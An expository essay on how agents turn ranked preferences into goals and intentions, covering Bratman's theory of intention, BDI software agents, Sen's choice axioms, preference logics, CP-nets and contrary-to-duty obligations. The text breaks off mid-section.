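# How an agent ranks outcomes and turns its preferences into committed objectives

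## Wanting, preferring and committing: the basic terms

An agent, as philosophers and computer scientists use the term, is anything that acts on a view of its surroundings to bring something about. People, firms and programs that sequence aircraft are all agents. Agents usually want more than they can have, because some of what they want is out of reach, some may be illegal, and the rest may be incompatible. The theory of practical reasoning deals with how an agent gets from these wants to a definite aim, and logicians have tried to express that process as rules precise enough for a computer to apply. The basic unit in the accounts discussed here is the outcome, a state of affairs that an agent may bring about or that may simply occur.

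*The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) uses the running example of Alice, who is deciding how to spend Saturday afternoon. She would most like to visit John. Her second choice is to visit her parents, who live close to him, and her third is to stay at home and watch a film. Then she learns that John is away for the weekend, so she decides to visit her parents.

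What Alice wants depends on what we mean by "want". She finds visiting John, visiting her parents and seeing a film all acceptable. She likes visiting John best, even though he is away. She can only visit her parents or see a film, and she settles on visiting her parents. Had John been at home, she would have settled on the outcome she liked best, and nobody would have had much reason to distinguish liking an outcome best from settling on it.

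A preference ordering ranks outcomes from better to worse. It may be partial, meaning that the agent leaves some pairs unranked. The feasible set contains the outcomes still open to the agent in its circumstances. Alice's three options form a fallback list (a "chain" in the technical papers), an ordered list of acceptable alternatives, each of which she takes up only if the ones before it are unavailable. Governatori and colleagues use such lists to define an agent's attitudes. A desire is any acceptable outcome on a list, provided no stronger rule opposes it. The goal is the preferred desire, and the intention is the best outcome that does not conflict with the agent's beliefs. By these definitions, Alice still has the goal of visiting John on a weekend when she knows he is away, though most people, and most other authors, don't use "goal" this way.

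A social intention is an intention that violates no norm in force. In a variant of the story, John is at home, but he is serving a sentence of home confinement for a minor crime, and the law bars visitors for the first two months. Alice could still go and knock on his door, but if she is unwilling to break the law, she will again go to her parents, and visiting them is her social intention. The term "committed objective" covers both intentions and social intentions where the difference does not matter.

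### Bratman on desire and intention

On the older desire-belief model, to intend something is to have suitable desires and beliefs. Alice's intention to see her parents would consist of her liking for the visit and some beliefs about it, with no separate state of intention. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action at Stanford, rejected this model in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984). He starts from the observation that people settle matters in advance, sometimes choosing between conflicting options that their desires and beliefs leave equally attractive. In such a case the settling must add something, because the desires and beliefs alone did not favour any of the options.

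On Bratman's account, intentions for the future are typically parts of plans, which let people coordinate what they do today with what they do tomorrow and with what others do. Intentions must be consistent because a plan is bad for coordination if its parts cannot all come true or if it doesn't fit the world the agent lives in. Bratman distinguishes two kinds of consistency. An agent's intentions are weakly consistent if they could all go into one overall plan that is free of internal conflict. They are strongly consistent if they could all go into one overall plan that is also consistent with the agent's beliefs, so that, roughly, the whole plan could succeed while the beliefs are true. He argues that a rational agent's intentions should be strongly consistent, other things being equal.

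Desires, unlike intentions, need not be consistent with each other or with the agent's beliefs. Bratman may rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, even though he knows he cannot do both. If he *intended* to do both, knowing the same thing, he would be open to criticism. Similarly, Alice can go on wishing that she could see John while believing that he is away, but she cannot sensibly intend to see him.

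The demand does not require an agent to be confident of success. Someone playing a hard video game may doubt that he will hit the target and still intend to hit it, because nothing he believes rules it out. Bratman then adds a second game, played with the other hand, and links the machines so that they shut down if both targets are about to be hit. The player is rewarded for hitting either target and knows that he cannot hit both. Trying for each of them is a reasonable strategy. But if trying for a target meant intending to hit it, the player would have two intentions that he knows cannot both succeed, and he would be irrational. Bratman concludes that the player does not have both intentions, and since the two games are alike, there is no reason to think he has only one, so he has neither. An agent can therefore work towards an outcome, and even reach it on purpose, without having settled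 on it in the sense that planning requires.

Bratman described his case against the desire-belief model as indirect, since he sets out a theory of intention without that model and relies on the theory's plausibility. Philosophers still disagree about what an intention is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), most philosophers of action now treat intention for the future as a mental state, but some followers of Elizabeth Anscombe hold that a person who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already, in a thin sense, on the way to visiting it. People who build agents have not had to settle this dispute. They took from Bratman the role that intentions play in further reasoning, which Bratman (1987) developed in a book-length theory of intentions as elements of partial plans.

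### From plans to software agents

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that deliberation takes time, during which the world may change. An idealised agent could recalculate at every instant which available action has the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result when each possible result is weighted by its probability. No real agent, human or robot, can do this, but plans reduce the work. An agent who has decided to attend a meeting at a certain hour can work out how to get there, can ignore options that would make her miss it, and can usually base her other plans on the assumption that she will be there.

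Plans do this even when they are incomplete, and leaving them incomplete has some advantage. Suppose someone plans to spend all her cash on lunch. This conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan merely to buy the book, since she may still pay by card. In the architecture that Bratman and colleagues sketch, one component proposes means to the ends already adopted and another detects new opportunities and threats. A filter then compares the proposals with existing plans, and normally only those that pass are weighed against one another. An override lets some incompatible options through, which matters for when an agent should reopen a commitment. The filter itself must take little computation, or it would not save any.

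This is an early form of the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Rao and Georgeff (1991) formalized the model in a logic in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. They represent the agent's situation by sets of possible worlds, each with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. One set contains the worlds that the agent believes possible. From the futures in these worlds, the agent selects some as goals, and from those it selects the ones it commits to attempting. Desires may conflict with one another, but goals are chosen desires that are mutually consistent and that the agent believes it can achieve. For example, Alice cannot have the goal of visiting John once she knows he is away.

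Committing to an objective does not make an agent intend everything it expects to follow. For example, a patient who believes that fillings always hurt may intend to have a tooth filled without intending the pain.

A program's beliefs are its stored information about the environment, its desires are its record of objectives and their priorities, and its intentions are its record of the course of action it has currently chosen. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain why a program needs to record its intentions. Storing the choice lets it reconsider only some of the time. Reconsidering at every step would waste time it could spend acting, while never reconsidering could leave it following a plan that events have made useless. Rao and Georgeff's interpreter repeatedly generates options from recent events, deliberates, adds the selected options to its intentions, carries out any action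 that is due, takes in new events, and drops whatever it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

OASIS, an air-traffic system, was tested in a trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. Each arriving aircraft had its own software agent, and up to seventy or eighty agents ran at once. Objectives in such a system can easily compete, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01, and getting as many aircraft as possible onto the runway. An aircraft agent's beliefs include the possible wind speeds at points along the route. Its desired flight paths are those that arrive at the assigned time, and its intended paths are the best of these, judged by fuel consumption, aircraft performance and similar criteria.

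### Rules with exceptions, and duties with fallbacks

Governatori and colleagues keep the distinctions between belief, desire and intention but express them through defeasible rules instead of possible worlds. A defeasible rule is an if-then rule whose conclusion holds unless there is enough evidence against it. Most rules people live by are of this kind.

One example concerns a son who, as a rule, does not want to go to Italy in August, because the weather is too hot and Rome is too crowded. This August, his parents are celebrating their wedding anniversary in Rome. A second rule favours going to Rome for the anniversary, which means going to Italy. The rules alone do not resolve this conflict, so a superiority relation, a stated priority between conflicting rules, determines which one prevails. Here the anniversary rule prevails over the August rule, and the son has the goal of going to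 Italy. The August rule still holds, and in a year without an anniversary he would stay away. A conclusion that was sound on less information can therefore lapse when more arrives. Because the priority holds between the rules themselves, no one has to estimate how much the heat matters compared with filial duty.

Superiority, which determines which of two conflicting rules wins, is easily confused with the order of a fallback list, which determines what comes next when an outcome on the list is unavailable. A fallback list can apply even when only one rule is involved.

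The lists come from the logic of duties, in which a contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when someone violates another obligation. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, anyone who drives a car must cause no damage to others; failing that, the driver must compensate them; failing that, there is an obligation of foreclosure. Alice's Saturday list has the same form: visit John; failing that, visit her parents; failing that, watch a film. But the driver reaches the second item by doing something wrong, whereas Alice reaches hers because John has gone away.

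### The complaint against ready-made intentions

Governatori and colleagues carry this device over from duties to wants because they object to how the BDI tradition handles desires and intentions. They argue that it treats an agent's desires and intentions as separate inputs, fixed in advance, and only afterwards uses additional axioms to check whether they are consistent. They quote Rao and Georgeff's statement that intention has "equal status" with belief and desire. If none of the three can be fully defined in terms of the others, an agent may start out intending to visit John while believing he is away, and the system will detect the contradiction only when it checks for consistency. Governatori and colleagues propose starting with ranked outcomes and deriving desires, goals and intentions from them, taking beliefs and norms into account during the derivation.

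This is somewhat too sweeping as history. According to Rao and Georgeff, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had already defined intentions in terms of beliefs and goals. Rao and Georgeff's own logic builds the fit between goals and beliefs into the structure of the possible worlds, and their 1995 interpreter forms intentions through deliberation in every cycle. Governatori and colleagues themselves say that BOID, a later architecture that adds obligations to the other three attitudes, lets beliefs defeat any conflicting intention.

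A narrower version of the complaint seems to me harder to answer.

Rao and Georgeff's 1995 paper starts from decision trees with numerical payoffs, but its logic reduces the payoffs to two values, so the agent either desires a thing or does not. The logic therefore omits the ranking, and a deliberation procedure supplied by the designer has to choose the best option. Alice's reasoning depends on that ranking, in which her parents come after John and before the film. Governatori and colleagues point out that without a ranked list, the designer would need as many additional rules as the list has items, plus further machinery to relate them to beliefs and norms.

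Governatori and colleagues concede that turning a description in ordinary language into formal rules is notoriously hard. Their account is also in some tension with Bratman, whose theory inspired the BDI model. He held that intentions cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs, partly because an agent can settle on one of two equally attractive options just by choosing it. An agent of the kind that Governatori and colleagues describe cannot do this when the first choices on two of its lists conflict. Neither list yields a preferred outcome until the agent has a priority between the two rules.

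## Ranking outcomes and choosing from what is available

An agent with two conflicting lists is stuck because its ranking doesn't compare some of the options. Economists and philosophers have worked out which properties a ranking needs to determine a choice, and what happens to choice when the ranking is incomplete.

### Better, equally good and unranked

Alice strictly prefers visiting John to visiting her parents if she thinks visiting John is better. She is indifferent between two films if she thinks they are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives both notions from a single relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. Outcome A is strictly better than B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The two are equally good, written A ~ B, if both hold.

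If neither holds, the agent has not ranked the pair. This differs from indifference, where a small improvement to one outcome should be enough to decide between them. If Alice is indifferent between two films, a free ice cream with one of them should make her prefer that one. But if someone cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, telling her that one small pyramid would survive is unlikely to help.

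A ranking is complete if it ranks every pair of outcomes. Economists commonly assume completeness, though people can often choose without it. Someone choosing one of five objects who prefers A to each of the others does not need to rank the other four. She needs more of the ranking only if A might be unavailable. Some gaps in a ranking close on reflection, because the person already had a preference she had not noticed. Others could close in several ways, and some may never close, because the outcomes differ in respects that the person cannot weigh against each other.

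A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. Real people's preferences can violate this condition. For example, suppose someone who dislikes sugar is offered a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the cup before. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

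The best-known argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She owns A. A dealer offers her C in exchange for A and ten cents, and she accepts. He then sells her B for C and ten cents, and A for B and another ten. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can begin again. The argument assumes that she will pay for each swap no matter how much she has already paid, but a collector who noticed the pattern might stop. A more basic defect is that her preferences don't determine which of the three stamps to choose, since for each one there is another she prefers. The coffee drinker's preferences are not transitive either, but they contain no circle of strict preferences, so she can choose the unsweetened cup.

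The usual names for transitive rankings depend on whether they allow ties between different outcomes and whether they allow gaps.

| Type of ranking | Ties allowed | Gaps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preorder | yes | yes |
| Partial order | no | yes |
| Total preorder | yes | no |
| Total (or linear) order | no | no |

Alice's fallback list is a total order of three outcomes. Such a list records only which outcomes are better, not by how much. A satisfaction degree gives each outcome a number for its position on the list, but any other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well.

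### From a ranking to a choice

A choice function takes any feasible set and returns the outcomes in it that the agent has not ruled out. It must return at least one, unless the set is empty. The obvious way to build one from a ranking is to return the best elements:

C(S) = the outcomes x in S such that x ≽ y for every y in S.

Alice's three outcomes can form seven non-empty feasible sets. Visiting John is best in the four sets that include it, visiting her parents is best in the two that include it but not John, and the film is best only when it is the sole option. Her ranking of three outcomes therefore determines her choice in all seven sets, and a ranking of ten outcomes would determine it in 1,023.

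An agent could pick a single outcome from each of the seven sets in 24 ways, since it has three options in the full set and two in each of the three pairs. But there are only six strict rankings of three outcomes, so 18 of the 24 patterns do not come from any of them.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen studied the conditions that distinguish choices based on a ranking from other choices. His property alpha requires that an outcome chosen from a set is also chosen from every subset that contains it. For an agent that always picks exactly one outcome from whichever of three are available, alpha excludes exactly the 18 patterns of choice that don't fit any ranking.

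Suppose Alice would choose her parents if all three options were open, but the film if only her parents and the film remained. This violates alpha. She was not going to visit John anyway, so removing that option should not change her choice. No ranking produces this pattern, because any ranking that puts her parents first among the three also puts them above the film.

Still, she may have a reason. John lives near her parents, and perhaps she enjoys an afternoon with them because she knows she could walk over to see him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest who takes nothing when the only fruit left is one apple, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. In another example, a visitor would happily stay at a friend's house for tea, but hurries home when the friend offers a choice between tea and cocaine, because he has learned something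 about his friend from the offer.

A defender of alpha can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two pieces of fruit are different outcomes, so the choices do not violate the property. But if every change in the options counts as a change in the outcomes, no behaviour could violate alpha, which would make it uninformative. The examples also point to a more practical limit on fallback lists, which give the right answer only if losing the first item leaves the relative appeal of the others unchanged.

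Sen's property beta requires that if an agent chooses both of two outcomes from a set, it must choose both or neither from any larger set that contains the first. Suppose some friends can walk to three restaurants, and two of them tie as their favourites. If the friends then discover that they have a car and can reach two more restaurants, a new one may displace both favourites, but it should not displace only one. The function that returns the best elements satisfies beta exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive.

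Alpha and beta together are equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if an agent ever chooses X when Y is available, it never chooses Y without also choosing X from a set that contains both. The name comes from a programme Paul Samuelson began in 1938 to define preferences in terms of choices, without reference to states of mind. One difficulty is that on a weekend when John is away, nothing Alice does reveals that she would rather be with him. A follower of Samuelson has to appeal to what she would do if he were at home, while an agent with a fallback list keeps that information on record.

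### When the ranking has gaps

Suppose Alice cannot rank visiting her parents against seeing the film. This does not matter if John is at home, because visiting him is better than either. If he is away, neither remaining outcome is at least as good as the other, so the set of best elements is empty. The rule that returns the best elements then selects nothing, even though she finds both outcomes acceptable.

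The standard repair is to return every outcome that no other outcome in the set beats. Alice's choice now contains both the film and her parents. This rule works for any ranking, complete or not, that has no cycles of strict preference, and it always satisfies alpha.

It can violate beta, though. Suppose Alice could also watch the film with a friend, which she prefers to watching it alone but cannot rank against visiting her parents. When she can only visit her parents or watch the film alone, both are acceptable choices. When she can also watch the film with a friend, watching it alone is no longer acceptable, but visiting her parents still is. If she were indifferent between visiting her parents and watching the film alone, rather than unable to rank them, she would prefer watching it with a friend to both.

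Gaps in an agent's preferences also allow it to make a series of choices that leaves it worse off. Alice could give up seeing a film with a friend to visit her parents, and then give up the visit to see the film alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she likes the final option less than the one she started with. If she had committed to the visit after the first swap, she would not have made the second. This gives some extra support to Bratman's view that settling a matter does something that desires and beliefs do not.

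A single fallback list has no gaps because it ranks every item on it. Gaps between lists matter most when the agent cannot have the first item on each, for instance because one budget has to pay for both.

### Preferences between propositions

Alice's three options exclude one another, but many things people compare do not. Someone who says she prefers a dog to a cat may mean that she would rather have a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog. If she already has a cat, she may mean that she would like a dog as well. If she already has a dog, she may mean that she doesn't want a cat too.

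Sören Halldén and Georg Henrik von Wright published the first full logics of preference, in 1957 and 1963 respectively. Both adopted the first meaning, on which preferring p to q amounts to preferring p without q to q without p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) also reports that von Wright explained preference in terms of change. Someone who prefers p to q would rather lose q than p if she has both, and would rather gain p than q if she has neither. If she has only p, she would rather keep it than exchange it for q, and if she has only q, she would welcome exchanging it for p.

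Halldén and von Wright worked mainly with rules for manipulating sentences. Later logicians started by ranking possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. A proposition such as "Alice visits her parents" is true in many worlds, some much better than others. To compare two propositions, we therefore have to extend the ranking from single worlds to sets of worlds, and there are several ways to do that.

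Let a be the proposition that Alice visits her parents and b the proposition that she watches a film at home. Consider four worlds, from best to worst. In w1 she has a cheerful lunch with her parents. In w2 she watches a good film, and in w3 a dull one. In w4 she reaches her parents' house after spending most of the afternoon in a traffic jam. So a is true in w1 and w4, and b in w2 and w3.

| Way of comparing a with b | Worlds that decide it | Preferred proposition |
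|---|---|---|
| Best against best | w1 is better than w2 | a |
| Worst against worst | w3 is better than w4 | b |
| All against all | w1 is better than both b-worlds, w4 worse than both | neither |
| Every b-world has a better a-world | w1 is better than w2 and w3 | a |

The same ranking of worlds thus supports a preference for visiting, a preference for staying in, or no preference, depending on how the options are compared. Anyone who writes "a is preferred to b" into a formal system has to specify which comparison they mean.

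Comparing the best a-world with the best b-world gives the same answer here as asking whether every b-world has a better a-world. The two tests always agree when there are finitely many worlds and every pair is ranked, because an a-world that is better than the best b-world is better than all of them. They can differ when some pairs are unranked. Suppose there are two a-worlds and two b-worlds, each b-world is worse than a different a-world, and no other pair is ranked. Every b-world then has a better a-world, but there is no best a-world or best b-world.

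Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2008), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, define eight such comparisons by combining "every" and "some" with strict and weak preference. They express these comparisons in a modal logic, which has operators for what holds in other worlds. One operator means "true in some world at least as good as this one", another means "true in some strictly better world", and a third means "true somewhere". The last comparison in the table translates directly as "for every world where b is true, there is a strictly better world where a is true".

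The all-against-all comparison, which requires every a-world to be better than every b-world, is harder to express. The natural formula requires b to be false in every world at least as good as an a-world. If the ranking is complete, every b-world must then be worse than every a-world, as intended. If the ranking has gaps, a b-world may be unranked against an a-world, and the formula wrongly counts it as worse. Van Benthem and colleagues prove that no formula of their language expresses the comparison correctly for rankings with gaps.

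They take von Wright to have had all against all in mind. This reading justifies his principle that preferring flying to taking a bus or a train amounts to preferring flying to each of them. Likewise, a traveller who prefers "bus or train" to walking must prefer each of the two to walking. Under best against best, the traveller would prefer "bus or train" to walking if one train journey were better than any walk, however bad the bus.

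The appropriate comparison depends on how much control the agent has. If Alice can choose which a-world comes about, say by checking the traffic and leaving early, it makes sense for her to compare the best worlds. A cautious agent who can't choose may care more about the worst worlds. Under Chenwei Shi and Yang Sun's 2021 proposal, one proposition is at least as good as another only if its best world is at least as good as the other's best world and its worst is at least as good as the other's worst. With Alice's four worlds, this leaves a and b unranked, because a has the better best world but b has the better worst world.

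None of these comparisons includes probability. The traffic jam in w4 counts the same whether it happens once in a thousand Saturdays or every other week. Even if the agent knows the odds, a ranking of worlds can't represent them.

Comparing two options by their best cases is close to using a fallback list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a diner who prefers fish to meat and meat to vegetarian food. In a steakhouse that offers only steak or salad, she prefers steak. The restaurant removes her first choice but leaves her general ranking unchanged. Under this comparison, and given suitable conditions, "a is preferred to b" is equivalent to "if a or b is to be true, then a is true and b is not."

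### Other things being equal

When people say they prefer one feature to another, they usually don't mean that every outcome with the first is better than every outcome with the second. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who remarked while choosing a living-room table with his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table was better than any square table that did not differ significantly from it in height, wood, finish, price and so on, not that every round table was better than every square one. Philosophers call this kind of preference ceteris paribus, Latin for "other things being equal".

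Von Wright built the ceteris paribus condition, "everything else being equal", into his logic. *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning* (Seligman and Girard, 2011) gives his example of preferring a raincoat to an umbrella, everything else being equal. Van Benthem and colleagues add boots to show what the condition does. Their speaker prefers the raincoat to the umbrella, with or without his boots, but he would rather have the umbrella and his boots than the raincoat and no boots. If preferring the raincoat meant preferring every situation with the raincoat to every situation with the umbrella, this last comparison would refute his preference. Under the ceteris paribus reading it is irrelevant, because the two situations also differ in whether he has his boots.

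To make this precise, van Benthem and colleagues use an idea of Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman. They choose a set of sentences whose truth values stay fixed, group together the worlds that agree on all of them, and compare worlds only within a group. The example has two groups, one with boots and one without. The preference for the raincoat holds because, within each group, every raincoat world is better than every umbrella world.

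Whether preferences are transitive can depend on which facts are held fixed. In von Wright's version, everything that the two propositions do not mention stays fixed, so the fixed facts change from one comparison to the next. Suppose someone prefers a raincoat to an umbrella and a hat to a raincoat, each time with other things equal. It does not follow that he prefers a hat to an umbrella in this sense. That would require every hat world to be better than every umbrella world with the same fixed facts, but there may be a world in which he has both, and it would have to be better than itself. If the same facts stay fixed throughout, transitivity holds, provided that the middle proposition is true somewhere.

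"Other things being equal" is also easy to confuse with "other things being normal". Someone who prefers red wine to white, unless she is eating fish, has a preference that holds under normal conditions. Fish defeats it, just as the wedding anniversary in Rome defeated the son's rule about August. Her preference fails the stricter test, which requires red to be better with or without fish. The raincoat preference passes the corresponding test because it holds with or without boots.

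### Conditional preference networks

A ranking that lists every outcome soon becomes too long to write down. If a dinner has ten features with two possible values each, there are 1,024 possible dinners. Boutilier and colleagues describe such rankings compactly with ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") preferences. In their conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, each feature is a node in a graph. An arrow runs from one feature, the parent, to another if the preference about the second depends on the value of the first. Each node has a table that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values, with all other features held fixed.

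Their smallest example has two features, soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, whatever the wine. With fish soup she prefers white wine, and with vegetable soup she prefers red. An arrow therefore runs from soup to wine. These three statements are enough to rank all four dinners:

fish and white ≻ fish and red ≻ vegetable and red ≻ vegetable and white

Each step in the ranking changes only the soup or the wine. Fish soup with white wine is better than fish soup with red because white suits fish soup. Fish soup with red is better than vegetable soup with red because fish soup is the better soup when the wine is the same. Vegetable soup with red is better than vegetable soup with white because red suits vegetable soup. The remaining comparisons follow by transitivity.

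The middle step commits the diner to preferring the right soup with the wrong wine over the wrong soup with the right wine, which she may not have noticed. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, a CP-net automatically gives the preference about a parent priority over the preference about its child. This may not be what a person means. Suppose the diner doesn't care which soup she has and only wants the wine to match. If we keep the arrow from soup to wine and enter indifference in the soup table, the statements contradict each other. Fish and white beats fish and red, which ties with vegetable and red, which beats vegetable and white, which ties with fish and white again. Her preference needs another representation, such as a single feature that covers both soup and wine.

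To find the best dinner, we set the features one at a time, parents before children, and give each its best value given those already set. This yields fish soup and then white wine. If some values are fixed in advance, we keep them and fill in the rest the same way. If the restaurant has run out of white wine, we get fish soup with red, the second-best dinner. If vegetable soup is the only soup left, we get vegetable soup with red.

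The procedure works because we can start from any outcome that respects the fixed values and turn it into the procedure's result by improving one feature at a time. No step makes the outcome worse, so no starting point can be better than the result. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of features. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a medical record whose author has preferences about how its images and notes should appear. When a reader changes how some of them appear, the program keeps the reader's recent choices fixed and recomputes the best display of everything else.

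*CP-nets* includes a proof that every net whose graph has no cycles has at least one ranking that satisfies it. To build one, we rank outcomes first by a feature that has no parents, then apply the same method to the remaining features within each of its values. If the graph has cycles, there may be no such ranking. Suppose one guest wants to wear the same colour as another, who wants to wear a different colour. Whatever they wear, one of them has a reason to change. In a net that contains both preferences, these changes eventually lead back to the starting outcome, so no ranking can satisfy it.

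Comparing two given outcomes is much harder than finding the best outcome. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), the problem is NP-hard even for acyclic nets, so no known method solves all cases quickly as the number of features grows. Often the net does not rank the two outcomes at all. Suppose the dinner example also includes a main course. The diner prefers meat to fish, and she prefers to have fish soup if the main course is meat and vegetable soup if it is fish. The net does not rank a meat course with vegetable soup and white wine against a fish course with vegetable soup and red wine. The meat dinner goes against her preferences about soup and wine, while the fish dinner goes against only her preference about the main course.

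Such gaps can leave an agent without a clear fallback when its best outcome is unavailable. Suppose it prefers a1 to a2 and b1 to b2, and neither preference depends on the other. Then a1 with b1 is best and a2 with b2 is worst. If a1 and b1 are each available but not together, the agent has to choose between a1 with b2 and a2 with b1, and its net does not rank them. The procedure for finding the best outcome does not help, because it can hold individual values fixed but cannot exclude a combination. A fallback list would have to place one of the two outcomes above the other, so the person who writes it has to specify more.

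The two devices also differ in whether they include unacceptable outcomes. A CP-net covers every combination of values, including dinners the diner would refuse, and doesn't mark the point at which she would rather not eat. A fallback list contains only acceptable outcomes. Alice's list ends after John, her parents and the film, even though she could spend Saturday in many other ways.

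## Contrary-to-duty rules as ordered lists of fallbacks

Logicians studied contrary-to-duty rules because the standard logic of obligation cannot represent even a simple one. Researchers applied the same form to an agent's wants much later.

### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man, Jones, whose neighbours need his help. Four sentences are true of him:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
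- If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. A good formal version should keep both features. Jones's primary duty is to go. The duty not to tell is the contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only if Jones fails to go.

Standard deontic logic adds an operator O, "it ought to be that", to ordinary logic. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) traces it to von Wright's work of 1951. The puzzle depends on three of the logic's principles. First, every logical truth ought to be the case. Second, if it ought to be that p implies q, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q. Third, obligations never conflict, so Op and O¬p cannot both hold.

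Let g mean that Jones goes and t that he tells his neighbours. His duty to go is Og. The conditional sentences are less straightforward, because O can cover a whole conditional or only its second half. Suppose we write them as

O(g → t) and ¬g → O¬t

Jones ought to go, and it ought to be that he tells them if he goes, so he ought to tell them. But if he does not go, he ought not to tell them, and he does not go, so he ought not to tell them. This gives both Ot and O¬t, which is a contradiction.

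Moving the O avoids the contradiction but makes a sentence redundant. If we write g → Ot, the sentence follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, because in ordinary logic a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. "If Jones goes, he ought to burn their house down" follows in the same way. If we write O(¬g → ¬t) instead, the sentence follows from the duty to go. "If g, then if not g, not t" is a logical truth, so it ought to be the case, and combining it with Og gives O(¬g → ¬t). The same argument gives O(¬g → t), which says it ought to be that if Jones doesn't go, he tells them he is coming.

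| "If he goes, he ought to tell" | "If he does not go, he ought not to tell" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | contradiction |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | the sentence about going is redundant |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | the sentence about not going is redundant |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | both are redundant |

The puzzle is still a standard test. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) recasts it with a manager who ought to review a budget. She ought to submit the budget for approval if she has reviewed it, and not otherwise. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists several families of proposed solutions, including logics in which duties change over time and logics in which every duty is relative to a condition.

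Timing helps with the Jones case because we can say that his duty to go lapses once it is too late. Prakken and Sergot (1997), in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, point out that it does not help with James Forrester's "gentle murderer". In that case, nobody ought to kill, but anyone who does kill ought to kill gently. The killing and the gentle killing are a single event, so timing cannot separate the two duties. Killing gently entails killing, and in standard deontic logic a duty to do something is also a duty to do whatever that entails. The murderer therefore ought to kill, which contradicts the ban. Giving up the entailment principle would avoid the contradiction, but Prakken and Sergot think we need some form of it, because someone told not to kill must be able to infer that he ought not to kill by strangling.

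### Ranking worlds by how ideal they are

Standard deontic logic divides worlds into ideal ones and the rest, so it cannot represent one bad world as better than another. In 1969 Bengt Hansson proposed ranking the worlds instead, and David Lewis later generalised the idea. In their logics, O(B | A), read as "given A, it ought to be that B", is true when B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. An unconditional duty depends on the best of all worlds.

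Jones's case needs only four worlds, ranked here from best to worst:

goes and tells ≻ goes without telling ≻ stays and says nothing ≻ stays after telling

In the best world he goes and tells, so he ought to do both. To find what he ought to do if he stays, we ignore the two worlds in which he goes. The better of the remaining two is the one where he says nothing, so O(¬t | ¬g) holds. This second-best obligation comes from the same reasoning that led the diner in the steakhouse to steak.

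The duty to tell and the duty not to tell no longer conflict, because they have different conditions. Neither conditional is redundant. If we swapped the two worst worlds, Jones would have a duty to tell his neighbours even if he stayed, but his other duties would not change.

However, from O(¬t | ¬g) and the fact that Jones stays at home, we cannot conclude unconditionally that he ought not to tell. If we could, the contradiction would return. Many logicians regard this restriction as a defect, since a rule about what to do after a violation seems useless if the violation does not trigger it. Prakken and Sergot defend the restriction by treating the condition as a context, a set of facts that we take for granted when we judge what is best. For example, a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. An owner who is determined to have a fence still has a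 duty to have none, since he could take it down.

The second-best duty becomes unconditional only when nobody can change the context any more. If I broke a promise yesterday, I can't change that today, so my duty to apologise is unconditional. In these logics I also no longer have a duty to keep the promise, because whatever ought to be the case must be possible.

Prakken and Sergot also found that a ranking can be too permissive. Suppose the cottage rules are that there must be no dog, that if there is a dog there must be a warning sign, and that there must be no sign, all without exceptions. A ranking can satisfy all three, even though on a natural reading they conflict as soon as a dog is possible. The best worlds have neither dog nor sign, and the best worlds with a dog have a sign. The logic does not require second-best worlds to resemble the best ones in other respects. The same problem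 arises over time. If I miss my neighbour's birthday party, I still have to pay my taxes next week, but the ranking does not guarantee that I pay them in the best remaining futures.

### Merging a duty with its repair

When duties come from a ranking of worlds, the second-best duty has to be derived from the ranking. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, instead state it explicitly in the norm. In A ⊗ B, A is obligatory and B repairs a violation of A. In A ⊗ B ⊗ C, C repairs a violation of B.

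Governatori and Rotolo call a contrary-to-duty obligation a special kind of exception, which could be misleading. Suppose that cottages may not have fences, except by the sea, and that a fence put up in breach of this ban must be white. An owner by the sea breaks no rule by putting up a fence, because the ban doesn't apply there. An inland owner with a white fence complies with the colour rule but still violates the ban, and must pay any fine for having a fence. Prakken and Sergot use this contrast to argue against logics in which the fallback duty defeats the primary one. Governatori and Rotolo agree that the primary duty remains in force. By "exception" they mean that the person has a second, less good way of complying.

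Two properties govern the form of a list:

A ⊗ (B ⊗ C) ≡ (A ⊗ B) ⊗ C

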